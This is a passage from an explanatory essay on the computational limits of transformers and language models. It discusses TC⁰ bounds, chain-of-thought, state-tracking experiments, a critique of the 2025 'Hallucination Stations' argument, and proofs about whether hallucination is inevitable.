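| With about n intermediate tokens | Permutation tracking and much else, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Averaging hard for what it can solve |
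| With polynomially many intermediate tokens | Exactly P | Averaging hard |
| With polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly TC⁰ | Averaging hard |
| With blank tokens and about (log n)ᵈ repeats of some layers, d ≥ 1 | Exactly TCᵈ | Averaging hard |

Intermediate tokens help because the model can store intermediate results in them. In the room problem, it can write down the arrangement after each swap and read it back before the next. Each step is then a small look-up, and n swaps take a number of tokens proportional to n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved more generally that t intermediate tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the abstract step-by-step computer of Turing's 1936 proof. The benefit depends heavily on the number of tokens. They could not name any problem for which a logarithmic number would help, and they remark that a polynomial number probably requires too much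 computation to be practical.

Many short chains of thought cannot always replace one long one. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a graph in which a starting point connects to exactly one of two targets, and the task is to identify that target. One chain of polynomial length can solve this. But a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is itself a TC⁰ computation, so it does little better than guessing on large graphs, provided that TC⁰ does not contain all of L. This matters for products that sample several answers and return the most common one.

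Padding means adding blank tokens after the input, which gives the transformer more positions to work in at the same time. For a text of n tokens, n² blanks provide one for every pair of positions, and nᵏ blanks provide one for every choice of k positions. A text of 1,000 tokens would need a million blanks to cover all its pairs. Padding lets the transformer compute everything in TC⁰ but nothing beyond it, because the blanks add no sequential steps.

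Repeating a block of layers adds sequential steps. Running the block about log n times gives one repeat for each round of pairing, which is enough to solve the room problem. This needs no extra weights, but the model is no longer a fixed-depth transformer.

Chips use number formats with fixed precision, so strictly speaking the first row of the table covers every real model. Merrill and Sabharwal's logic paper explains why that row can mislead. To spread its attention evenly over n tokens, a model must give each a weight of 1/n, which a fixed format rounds to zero once n is large enough. By their formula, this happens beyond 2¹³⁴ tokens (about 2 × 10⁴⁰) for bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. (They print 10⁴², which is too high.) The limit is about 67 million tokens for the ordinary 16-bit format, but only 2,048 for an 8-bit format. Logarithmic precision therefore describes a 16-bit model better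 at practical lengths, though perhaps not an 8-bit one.

Fixed precision can also cancel the benefit of intermediate tokens. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, analysed the original transformer design, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output. They assumed softmax, a fixed floating-point format and no positional encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token is. Even if such a model writes tokens and reads them back, it can test only how often each token occurs in the input, up to some cap. For example, it can check whether there are exactly five a's, but not whether there are more a's than b's. The cap comes from rounding. In a format that can store 8 and 10 but not 9, adding 1 to 8 gives 8 again, so repeated additions never get past 8. Such a model cannot track room swaps at all, because it has no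 access to their order.

### A family of inputs and one context window

Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that in these theorems the same transformer must handle inputs of every length. A deployed model, however, has a fixed context window. For a single fixed length, membership in TC⁰ does not rule out any function, because every function of a fixed number of bits has a circuit of small depth, even if that circuit is an enormous look-up table.

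The pairing method gives a more realistic example. In each round, attention fetches a combined permutation from further back, and a feed-forward network then looks up the product of two permutations. The network can do this if it is wide enough to cover all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. If each round takes one layer, 18 layers are enough for 262,144 swaps and 32 for more than four billion. The theorem does not rule out a 32-layer transformer that tracks five people perfectly throughout its context window.

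The TC⁰ result does not give an input length at which a transformer with 32 layers must fail. Minsky and Papert's parity theorem was more useful in this respect, because it gave the order a perceptron needs for each size of picture.

If the conjecture is true, no set of weights lets a fixed design solve the room problem at every length. A model that succeeds on short lists must start to fail at some greater length, though that length may be far beyond its context window. This is a reason to test any model on inputs longer than those in its training data.

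### Hard attention and hand-set weights

The theorems about what transformers can do have premises too. The TC⁰ limit covers softmax attention, but every positive result in the table assumes averaging hard attention. The chain-of-thought construction also needs two small changes to the standard design. Each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself, and each layer can choose which part of a vector to normalize (rescale) before using it.

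The form of attention matters at one step in that construction. To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer has to find the earlier token that carries a particular number. It represents each number x by the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise. For 1,000 and 1,001, it falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Hard attention picks the right token however small the difference. Softmax would weight the two tokens almost equally unless the model multiplied the scores by about 10¹³. Scaling would not help in a 32-bit format, which would store both scores as 1.

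It may be possible to close this gap. In the padding paper, Merrill and Sabharwal note that softmax can approximate averaging hard attention if training makes it sharp enough. The approximation holds for a fixed length but breaks down on longer inputs. Because a deployed model has a fixed maximum length, the positive results are more plausible for it, though the same limit weakens the limitation result. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report later work in which softmax imitates most forms of hard attention, and a 2026 proof that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision and unlimited intermediate tokens can simulate any Turing machine.

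The other gap, which is harder to close, is that these proofs set the weights by hand. They show that the resulting transformer works, but not that training would find such weights. The LIMIT experiments found the same gap between the existence of query vectors and a model learning to produce them.

### An experiment on state tracking

In *state tracking* tasks, such as the room problem, a series of events changes a situation and the model has to report the result. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of such tasks written as changes to variables and divided into four levels. At the first level, variables only receive their initial values. At the second, new values can overwrite old ones. At the third, an amount can be added to a variable's current value, with the total wrapping around as on a clock. At the fourth,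 two variables can swap values. Only the fourth level is believed to be outside TC⁰.

The researchers trained small models with 275 million parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000 assignments. They compared transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design whose layers update a stored memory at each token. The models had to continue a sequence correctly without writing out their reasoning.

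| Task | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Initial values only | Failed on long sequences | Correct up to 64,000 assignments |
| Overwriting | Failed on long sequences | Correct up to 64,000 assignments |
| Adding to the current value | Failed on long sequences | Correct up to 64,000 assignments |
| Swapping | Did not fully learn even the training lengths | Learned the training lengths, failed on long sequences |

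The first three rows suggest that something other than the theorem explains the result in the last row. Their tasks are in TC⁰, yet the transformers failed on long versions of them too. On the first two, the better kind of transformer worked up to about ten times the training length, while the other kind failed as soon as sequences exceeded that length. On swaps, the transformers made mistakes at 256 assignments or fewer, where the theorem does not apply. The experiment is good evidence that transformers have trouble learning to track state, but it does not show that the TC⁰ limit is the cause.

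Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, found a similar contrast when they wrote permutation tasks as code with occasional print statements. Suitable recurrent models did well and transformers failed. However, recurrent models with linear updates can do worse than non-linear ones when the code does not fully reveal each change.

David Block objected to the parity theorem on the grounds that people may not need a machine to do the task. His objection is weaker here. The StateBench researchers examined Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. Many functions were as sensitive as the two harder StateBench levels, but many others were not sensitive at all.

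### Where current models stand

The same paper tested four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their performance fell to chance by the time inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The TC⁰ theorem cannot explain the failures on addition, because addition is in TC⁰. The theorem also does not cover reasoning models that write intermediate tokens.

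*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested permutations of five items. With just two events, Qwen3.8-27B gave the right final arrangement in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 when it wrote out intermediate steps. When it failed, it usually gave the latest event as the new arrangement. Two events need only one look-up, so depth cannot have been the obstacle. Lee notes more generally that the asymptotic limit does not establish the cause of errors on finite inputs.

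With reasoning switched on, the model was right in every case with 8, 16 or 32 events. It got the whole sequence of arrangements right in 6 of 8 cases with 128 events and in 1 of 4 cases with 256.

Lee also gave ten larger models five documents each, with 1,000 room swaps per document, and let them reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four models solved none. One document ended with everyone back in their original room, so a model that ignored the swaps would have scored one out of five.

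The number of tokens Sonnet used for reasoning grew almost in proportion to the number of swaps. The median was 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 30 per swap. This fits the theorem that a linear number of intermediate tokens is enough, though it does not show that the model uses the method in the proof. Five documents per length is a small sample, and Lee, who works for Attractor Dynamics, was promoting an alternative to unaided reasoning. Still, three models solved all five documents in which each answer depends on 1,000 successive swaps. Any claim that current language models cannot track permutations has to specify the number of swaps and whether the model may write out its reasoning.

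### A model that mixes attention with recurrent layers

Qwen3.5 is a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The premise table below uses a configuration file for one of its text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. A user uploaded this copy, so it is weaker evidence than a file from Qwen's own repository. The file has a `layer_types` entry, which Keras' *Qwen3_5Backbone model* describes as a list marking each layer as full or linear attention. Hugging Face's documentation identifies the linear layers as Gated DeltaNet and gives their ratio to full-attention layers as three to one.

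| Premise | Kind | What the documents show | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth does not grow with the input | Design | 32 layers | Met |
| Numbers have at most a constant times log n bits | Resources | The file sets a 32-bit format for part of the recurrent computation, and any fixed format satisfies the premise | Met |
| Inputs can be of any length | Task | 262,144 positions | Not met |
| All layers combine positions by attention | Design | One layer in four uses full attention, and the rest are recurrent | Not met |
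| No intermediate tokens | Design | Whoever runs the model decides how much it writes before answering | Not a matter documents can settle |

The recurrent layers take the model outside the theorem about transformers, but that does not prove that it can track permutations. Lee cites earlier work that puts some recurrent designs, including one called Mamba, in TC⁰ as well. For Gated DeltaNet, the answer depends on one setting. The layer keeps a grid of numbers S as its memory and updates it at each token by the rule

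Sₜ = α(I − βkkᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory as it is, k is a vector of length 1 that marks a place in the memory, and v is the new content. The number α controls how much of the old memory fades, and β controls how strongly the layer overwrites it. Suppose α = 1, v = 0 and k = (1, −1)/√2. If β = 2, the matrix in brackets is

(0 1)
(1 0)

which swaps the first two rows of the memory, exactly as two people swap rooms. If β can be no larger than 1, the closest the layer can get with this k is a matrix in which every entry is ½. That blends the two rows and loses the record of who was where.

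With β up to 2, for every state-tracking task with a finite number of states, there are weights that let Gated DeltaNet solve it. With β up to 1, it can handle every task in which new values overwrite old ones, but exactly which other tasks it can handle is unknown. Grazzi and colleagues had proved that such a layer cannot tell odd lengths from even ones if multiplication is exact. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a layer that can tell them apart by exploiting rounding, much as the eight-bit processor computed exclusive-or. The list of layer types in the Qwen file does not give the range of β, so applying these results requires checking the model's code.

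Even the larger range guarantees little about a trained model. Olmo-3-Hybrid, with 7 billion parameters, combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow β up to 2. StateBench tested it without training it on the benchmark's tasks, and it did no better than chance on swaps at any length.

A product built on any of these models can avoid the problem. Lee asked language models only to list which two people swapped on each line, and had an ordinary program apply the swaps in order. With 1,000 swaps, eight models solved every document this way, including four that had solved none by reasoning alone. Two much smaller models, with 4 billion parameters each, solved only three of the five documents. Replacing the language model with a simple text-matching rule also solved every document, because every line had the same form.

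## The 2025 argument that language-model agents must fail on hard tasks

A transformer's fixed depth limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Another argument starts from the total amount of arithmetic a model does, and it applies to agents as well as models. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to carry out a task, often with access to other software. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (July 2025) claimed that neither a language model nor an agent built on one can carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or check whether another agent has carried out such a task correctly. Varin Sikka was at Stanford University, and his father Vishal, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, was at the AI company Vianai Systems.

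Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model that reads N tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, performs about N²·d operations, whatever the text is about.
2. The time-hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, establishes that some problems need more operations than that.
3. A short prompt can describe such a problem.
4. Therefore a model or agent that receives the prompt "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

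The N² comes from attention, which scores every token against every other. Each score is an inner product that takes d multiplications. The paper's theorem concerns a prompt of N tokens containing a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N. The notation O(n³) means the number of steps grows no faster than a constant times n³.

### The reception in January 2026

Few people noticed the paper until Wired featured it in January 2026. Other outlets then covered it, including Futurism in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. That headline went well beyond the paper, which makes no claim about tasks below its threshold. The article did mention that the paper had not been peer reviewed. In Romania, HotNews.ro's *Un nou studiu susține că inteligența artificială dezvoltată în prezent se va* relayed a Gizmodo report that today's AI would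 hit a "mathematical wall". In Bulgaria, Dir.bg's *Учени* reported that there was concrete mathematical evidence that agents cannot be fully reliable.

Vishal Sikka was less categorical. He told Wired there was "no way they can be reliable", but Futurism also quotes him as saying that "you can build components around LLMs [large language models] that overcome those limitations". This is hard to reconcile with the published theorem, which names agents as well as models, because an agent is a model with components around it. He also had a commercial interest in the remedy. The paper cites his own company's website among the rigorous methods for constraining language models.

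### Seventeen tokens

The paper includes one measurement. On any input of 17 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, performed 109,243,372,873 operations. The model's vectors have 3,072 numbers, so N²·d is 17² × 3,072, or 887,808. The measured figure is about 123,000 times larger.

Nearly all the extra work comes from multiplying by the weights. For each token, the model multiplies by almost every weight once and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Llama-3.2-3B has about 3.21 billion weights, so 17 tokens take about 2 × 17 × 3.21 billion = 109.1 billion operations, within 0.1% of the measurement. Comparing and averaging the 17 tokens in all 28 layers takes only about 0.1 billion operations.

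The computation for the weights grows in proportion to N, while the computation for attention grows in proportion to N². Attention therefore takes more computation than the weights once a text reaches some tens of thousands of tokens, and the formula has the right rate of growth for very long texts. Sikka and Sikka mention a further term, N·d², but drop it because they say N is usually much larger than d, although in their own measurement N is 17 and d is 3,072.

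This mistake doesn't invalidate the argument, because a larger computation budget is still limited. But it does make N²·d unsuitable for working out which tasks a particular model can manage.

### What the time-hierarchy theorem proves

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. In the modern form of their theorem, if a time limit t₂(n) grows faster than t₁(n) log t₁(n), where n is the length of the input, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved within t₂(n) steps but not within t₁(n) steps.

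The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, and the task is to run that program on its own text for up to t₂(n) steps and then give the opposite of its answer. Suppose some program solved this task within t₁(n) steps on every input. When the input is that program's own text, t₂(n) steps are enough to run it to the end, so the correct answer is the opposite of the one it gives. This contradicts the assumption that it solves the task on every input. Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same trick.

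The constructed problem is artificial, and the theorem does not establish how long any familiar task takes. Applying it to multiplying matrices or planning deliveries would require a separate proof that every possible method for that task is slow, and such proofs are rare. Sikka and Sikka move from the existence of some hard problems to "the ones in our examples" without proving a minimum running time for those examples.

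Matrix multiplication is one of those examples. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the paper treats this as the minimum. But the method proves only that n³ multiplications are enough. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks, his method multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with 7¹⁰ multiplications (about 282 million), compared with 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) for the schoolbook method. Mathematicians have since found methods whose operation counts grow even more slowly with n, and nobody has proved that the task needs much more than n² operations.

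Even the schoolbook method falls below the paper's threshold when the length of the prompt is taken into account. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt that contains them has a length N of at least 2n² tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴. That is more than the schoolbook method's n³ multiplications for every n. For two 100 × 100 matrices, the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² is at least 400 million even before multiplying by d, while the schoolbook method uses one million multiplications.

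The paper's stated condition for failure is that the matrices' dimensions exceed the model's vocabulary size, the number of distinct tokens it knows. The N²·d formula does not include vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each matrix would have at least 10 billion entries, far more than the roughly one million tokens that fit in the context windows Sikka and Sikka cite.

Another example is the task of listing every string of k tokens drawn from a set of n. There are nᵏ such strings, about a trillion for n = 2 and k = 40, so no current model could write them all out. Sikka and Sikka also say that a model cannot correctly answer how many strings there are. But that number is nᵏ, and repeated squaring gives 2⁴⁰ in six multiplications.

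The paper can make this claim partly because it counts "accidentally" correct answers as hallucinations, on the grounds that the model did not carry out the task properly. A user who wants the number 2⁴⁰ probably doesn't care how the model got it. The hierarchy theorem shows only that a program that runs too fast will be wrong on some inputs. This worst-case result cannot justify the word "unavoidably" for a particular prompt.

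### The work in a whole answer

One version of Sikka and Sikka's paper gives N²·d as the computation needed to generate a single token, while another gives it as the computation needed to process the input. Both versions then treat it as a limit on everything a model or agent does. But a model writing a long answer does new computation for every token.

The table assumes a prompt of N = 1,000 tokens, vectors of d = 4,096 numbers and an answer of T = 100,000 tokens. Like the paper, it ignores the weights and the number of layers, so it understates the real totals.

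| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A cubic task of size N | N³ | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| The paper's limit | N²·d | 4.1 × 10⁹ |
| The whole answer, storing earlier results | N²·d + (TN + T²/2)·d | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| The whole answer, recomputing everything for each token | about ((N + T)³ − N³)·d/3 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Software that runs language models normally stores the results for earlier tokens, so the model only compares each new token with the ones before it. Even then, the whole answer takes about 5,100 times as many operations as N²·d and about 21,000 times as many as N³. Without the stored results, the total is more than a billion times N³.

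The argument has a further problem when N is smaller than d, as in the first two rows, because N³ is then smaller than N²·d. With these vectors, a task of n³ steps on a prompt of fewer than 4,096 tokens would fit within the paper's limit for a single token.

A model with enough operations for a task may still be unable to use them to complete it. Merrill and Sabharwal's chain-of-thought result guarantees one Turing-machine step per token, or 100,000 steps for this answer, while a cubic task of size 1,000 takes a billion. The operation count therefore invalidates the supposed proof that no model could complete such a task, but it does not prove that a model could.

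### The reply about reasoning models

Reasoning models write intermediate tokens before they answer. Sikka and Sikka considered whether this overcomes the limit, and said that "intuitively" they did not believe so, promising a more rigorous analysis later. Their first reason was that the basic operation still has the same limit, which a single step of the task may exceed. Their second was that the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning is far smaller than many tasks need.

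The first reason is weak because no computation contains a large step that cannot be divided. A Turing machine changes one symbol at a time, and any computation can be broken down into steps of that size. A limit on each step therefore limits the whole computation only if the number of steps is also limited.

The second reason supplies that limit, and it is sound. Sikka and Sikka refer to experiments at Apple with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for k disks has 2ᵏ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for twenty disks. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the solution is more than ten million tokens long, and a model with a context window of one million tokens cannot write it out in a single text, even if it can work out every move correctly.

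The paper reports that Apple researchers saw reasoning models' accuracy collapse as puzzles became more complex. A limited token budget can explain some of these collapses but not others. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at roughly 10 tokens per move. If a model fails there with a budget of 100,000 tokens, the cause is something other than the budget, perhaps how reliably the model carries out each move.

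### Checking an answer and finding one

The paper also claims that agents cannot check each other's work, since "verification of a task is often harder than the task itself". Its example is the travelling-salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. Sikka and Sikka say that checking a claimed shortest route through n cities requires comparing it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes. For 20 cities that is about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, which they round up to 10¹⁷.

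Checking whether a route is the shortest cannot be much harder than finding the shortest route. Anyone who can find the shortest route can check a claimed one by finding the shortest and comparing their lengths.

Neither task requires going through every route, either. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a much faster exact method. For each set of cities and each possible last city, it keeps only the shortest path from the start that covers the set and ends in that city. It can discard the longer paths because the order of the earlier cities doesn't affect the rest of the journey. For n cities this takes about n²·2ⁿ steps, or some 420 million for 20 cities, which is easy for a laptop. The method still takes exponential time, so it becomes impractical as the number of cities grows.

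Sometimes a check takes far less computation still. Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of 1 km. Every route must enter and leave each city, so it uses two roads there, each at least 1 km long. That adds up to at least 8 km over the four cities, and halving the total, because each road joins two cities, gives a minimum of 4 km. The route around the edge is exactly 4 km long, so no route is shorter, and there is no need to check the others. Sikka and Sikka rule out such shortcuts by requiring a check "without leveraging precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations", but a working agent has no reason to accept that condition.

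Their general argument also fails for matrix multiplication. They claim that if a task takes n³ steps, checking the result will generally take at least as many. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. His test multiplies a random vector x of zeros and ones by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times x. This takes 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, twenty such tests take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute the product by the standard method, and the chance that all twenty miss an error is less than one in a million.

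In *Automation and Validation* (2025), the mathematician John D. Cook makes the more usual assumption that checking a solution often takes far less computation than finding it. He says an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if users can identify the other 10%. He also warns that simple consistency checks, such as whether a transaction's inputs equal its outputs, can catch errors but cannot prove that an answer is correct.

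Sikka and Sikka's argument is stronger for software. It is easy to write a program that stops, but Turing's theorem rules out a general method for checking whether a program stops. They also mention model checking, which examines every state a system can reach, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. An agent can avoid some of this difficulty by writing programs in a form that is easy to check, but not when it must check somebody else's code.

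### Models and agents with tools

In one version of the paper, Sikka and Sikka write that their work concerns individual models, and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This concession undermines their theorem, because an agent that calls one model a hundred times can do as much arithmetic as a hundred copies that each run once. If the copies together can exceed the theorem's limit, so can the agent.

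Tools go further because they do work outside the model. To multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices stored in a file, an agent's model only has to write a few lines of code. The processor then does the billion multiplications, and the model never has to read the entries. Similarly, an ordinary program did the swaps in Lee's room-swap experiment.

The software company ServiceNow used this distinction to defend its products. Its chief product officer, Amit Zavery, said that the Sikkas' conclusions do not apply to ServiceNow's agents, which rely less on a language model, according to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, a summary of a report in The Register. Fortune (2026) describes his view that most companies confuse models that generate answers with the deterministic workflows that run a business. Zavery was selling those workflows, and while his description of the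 agents' design may well be accurate, it is not evidence that they are reliable.

| Premise | Kind | Llama-3.2-3B, one token | Llama-3.2-3B, long answer | ServiceNow's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total work is at most about N²·d | Resources | Not met for short texts; met for very long ones, apart from a constant factor | Not met | Undisclosed |
| Nothing outside the model works on the task | Design | Met | Met | Not met, by the company's account |
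| Every method for the task needs more work than the system does | Task | Not a matter documents can settle | Not a matter documents can settle | Not a matter documents can settle |

A weaker claim does hold. If a whole system performs at most B operations, and every method for a task needs more than B, the system cannot work out the answer. It can give the right answer only by luck or because somebody worked it out earlier. The same is true of a laptop or a data centre. For a model without tools, B can be fairly small, so it is reasonable to be wary of an instant answer to a question that seems to need a long calculation.

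Some commentary kept the stronger claim. Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* maintains that engineering can raise the limit but never remove it, and that a model which reaches it cannot recognize that it has failed. Every computer has some limit, so the first point is true but not specific to agents. The second doesn't follow from the hierarchy theorem, because recognizing that a calculation is long can be much easier than doing it. Still, it is reasonable to ask, as the column does, whether a model will recognize when to use a tool. A developer can test this, or can send every calculation of a certain kind to ordinary software, as Lee did.

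Agents' results in 2026 bear more on the headlines than on the theorem. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that software had sometimes come up with a conjecture, proved it and checked its own proof with very little help from people. In June, the best model in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, got six or seven of ten problems right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents cannot do functional work. But they don't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because nobody knows how many operations such problems require. For the same reason, the best model's three or four failures are not evidence that it ran out of operations.

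People can still have serious difficulty checking the results of long tasks. In September, OpenAI's agents produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems*, reported that mathematicians were still trying to understand the solution because it was nearly incomprehensible. A computer may still be able to check a proof quickly when people struggle to follow it. If an agent writes its proof in a formal language, an ordinary program can test each line against fixed rules, and the work this takes depends on the proof's length and form, not on how hard the proof was to find. People then have to confirm that the formal statement it proves is the Navier–Stokes problem.

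## Proofs that language models must hallucinate

Sikka and Sikka used "hallucinate" for any failure on a task too large for the model. More often the word means producing a plausible false statement, such as an invented birthday or court case. People cite two kinds of proof that language models must produce such statements. One, from the theory of computation, covers every program, but its conclusion is about a "truth" constructed for the proof. The other, from statistics, gives a minimum rate of false statements, but only for models that meet several conditions.

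### A truth that disagrees with every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes in a string of text and always eventually returns another. They assume a ground truth that gives the one correct output for every input string. They define a model as hallucinating if, no matter how much it is trained, its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

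The proof uses diagonalization, the technique behind the time-hierarchy theorem, with the models listed in one direction and all possible questions in the other. The table shows the first four of each, with invented numbers as answers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
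| Truth A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Truth B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Truth A adds 1 to each answer on the diagonal, so it differs from model 1 on question 1, from model 2 on question 2, and so on. Every model is wrong at least once, though model 2 is right about question 1. Truth B answers question n with the smallest positive number that none of models 1 to n gives for that question. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second onwards, and each later model on all but finitely many questions. To account for training, Xu and colleagues give each model a separate row for every amount of training data, so more data does not prevent these errors.

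Every deployed model runs on a computer, so it meets the premise of computability. A model that picks tokens at random becomes a computable function once its random numbers are fixed. However, the proof shows only that some truth exists on which the listed models fail. It constructs that truth from the models' own answers, and nothing connects that truth with facts about birthdays or court cases. For a single finished model, the result is almost trivial, because if the model answers 7 to some question, there is a possible truth in which the answer is 8.

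Xu and colleagues go further. They argue that the formal world is part of the real one, so nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world either. This would follow if people required a model to answer every question that can be posed. For example, no program can decide correctly, for every pair of statements in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other. A model that must say yes or no each time will get some of them wrong. But it need not get any wrong if it may also say "I don't know". (Their list of error-prone problems also includes tasks that take too long for current models, which is the argument from running time again.)

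The theorem also assumes that inputs can be any length. Like the TC⁰ limit, it therefore does not rule out a look-up table covering every input that fits in one context window, though nobody could build such a table for a window of realistic size.

Others who cite the theorem tend to drop these qualifications. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions the "defined formal world" but then calls hallucination an innate limitation and bases practical advice on that claim.

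### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They prove that there is a single truth on which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. (No program can compute that truth, because a model that did would make no errors.) They object that a model may err on infinitely many inputs and still err very rarely.

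Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many wrong, but the probability that a user's question is one of those is 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any truth and any distribution of questions, a certain training method makes the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, given enough good data. The method is rote memorization. It stores every question and answer in the training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and returns an empty string otherwise. With enough data, it is unlikely to be asked a question it has not stored. The empty string counts as a hallucination in this proof unless it is an acceptable answer, although most people would call it declining to answer.

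This reply also requires that the training questions be independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions, that every training answer be acceptable, and that there be enough data. To work out in advance how much data is enough, one needs some information about question length, such as a length that 99% of questions do not exceed. Without it, the error probability still falls towards zero as the data grows, but nobody can say beforehand how much data will bring it below a given level.

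Suppose questions use only 26 letters and the space, and just over 99.5% of them have at most 20 characters. For an error probability below 1%, with 99% confidence, the formula in the proof gives a training set of about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no training method can avoid this exponential growth in training data unless it relies on some regularity in language. They do not think useful models need so much data, because real language has such regularities.

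The positive theorem shows that errors on infinitely many inputs do not imply errors that users will often see, though it does not guarantee that any actual model will be reliable. If a chatbot invents facts every day, the cause must lie in its data, training or design.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation. They assume that the training documents are true and come from the same distribution as the text the model should imitate. Suzuki's group misread this work and set it aside as being about training data that differ from the real world. The two groups' results are compatible because the statistical bound applies to a given amount of data and shrinks as fewer facts remain unseen.

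A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to models that generate text. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in the distribution behind its training data. For example, if a calibrated model gives 100 statements a probability of 0.1% each, or 10% in total, those statements also total 10% in that distribution, even if a single one accounts for nearly all of it.

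The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of the paper's examples is who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. To estimate how many such facts the training data lack, Kalai and Vempala use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If 1,000 bird sightings include 50 species seen exactly once, about 50/1,000, or 5%, of future sightings will be of new species. Similarly, the share of training documents whose fact appears nowhere else estimates the probability that the next document will contain a new fact.

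In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

H ≥ M − C − 300R − 7/√n.

H is the share of the model's statements that are false. M is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once. C measures miscalibration and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. R is the ratio of true to false statements of this kind, and n is the number of training documents.

Suppose a million documents each state one fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear once, so M is 0.2. Suppose also that false statements of the same kind outnumber true ones by a million to one. For a perfectly calibrated model,

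H ≥ 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.1927,

so at least 19% of its statements are false. The reason is that about 20% of new documents would contain facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements, as a group, about the same 20%. But it cannot tell which of them are true, and only about one in a million is, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

Besides calibration, the proof needs these premises:

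- The model generates text without a prompt.
- Each document contains at most one fact, and every training document is true.
- False statements of the relevant kind greatly outnumber true ones.
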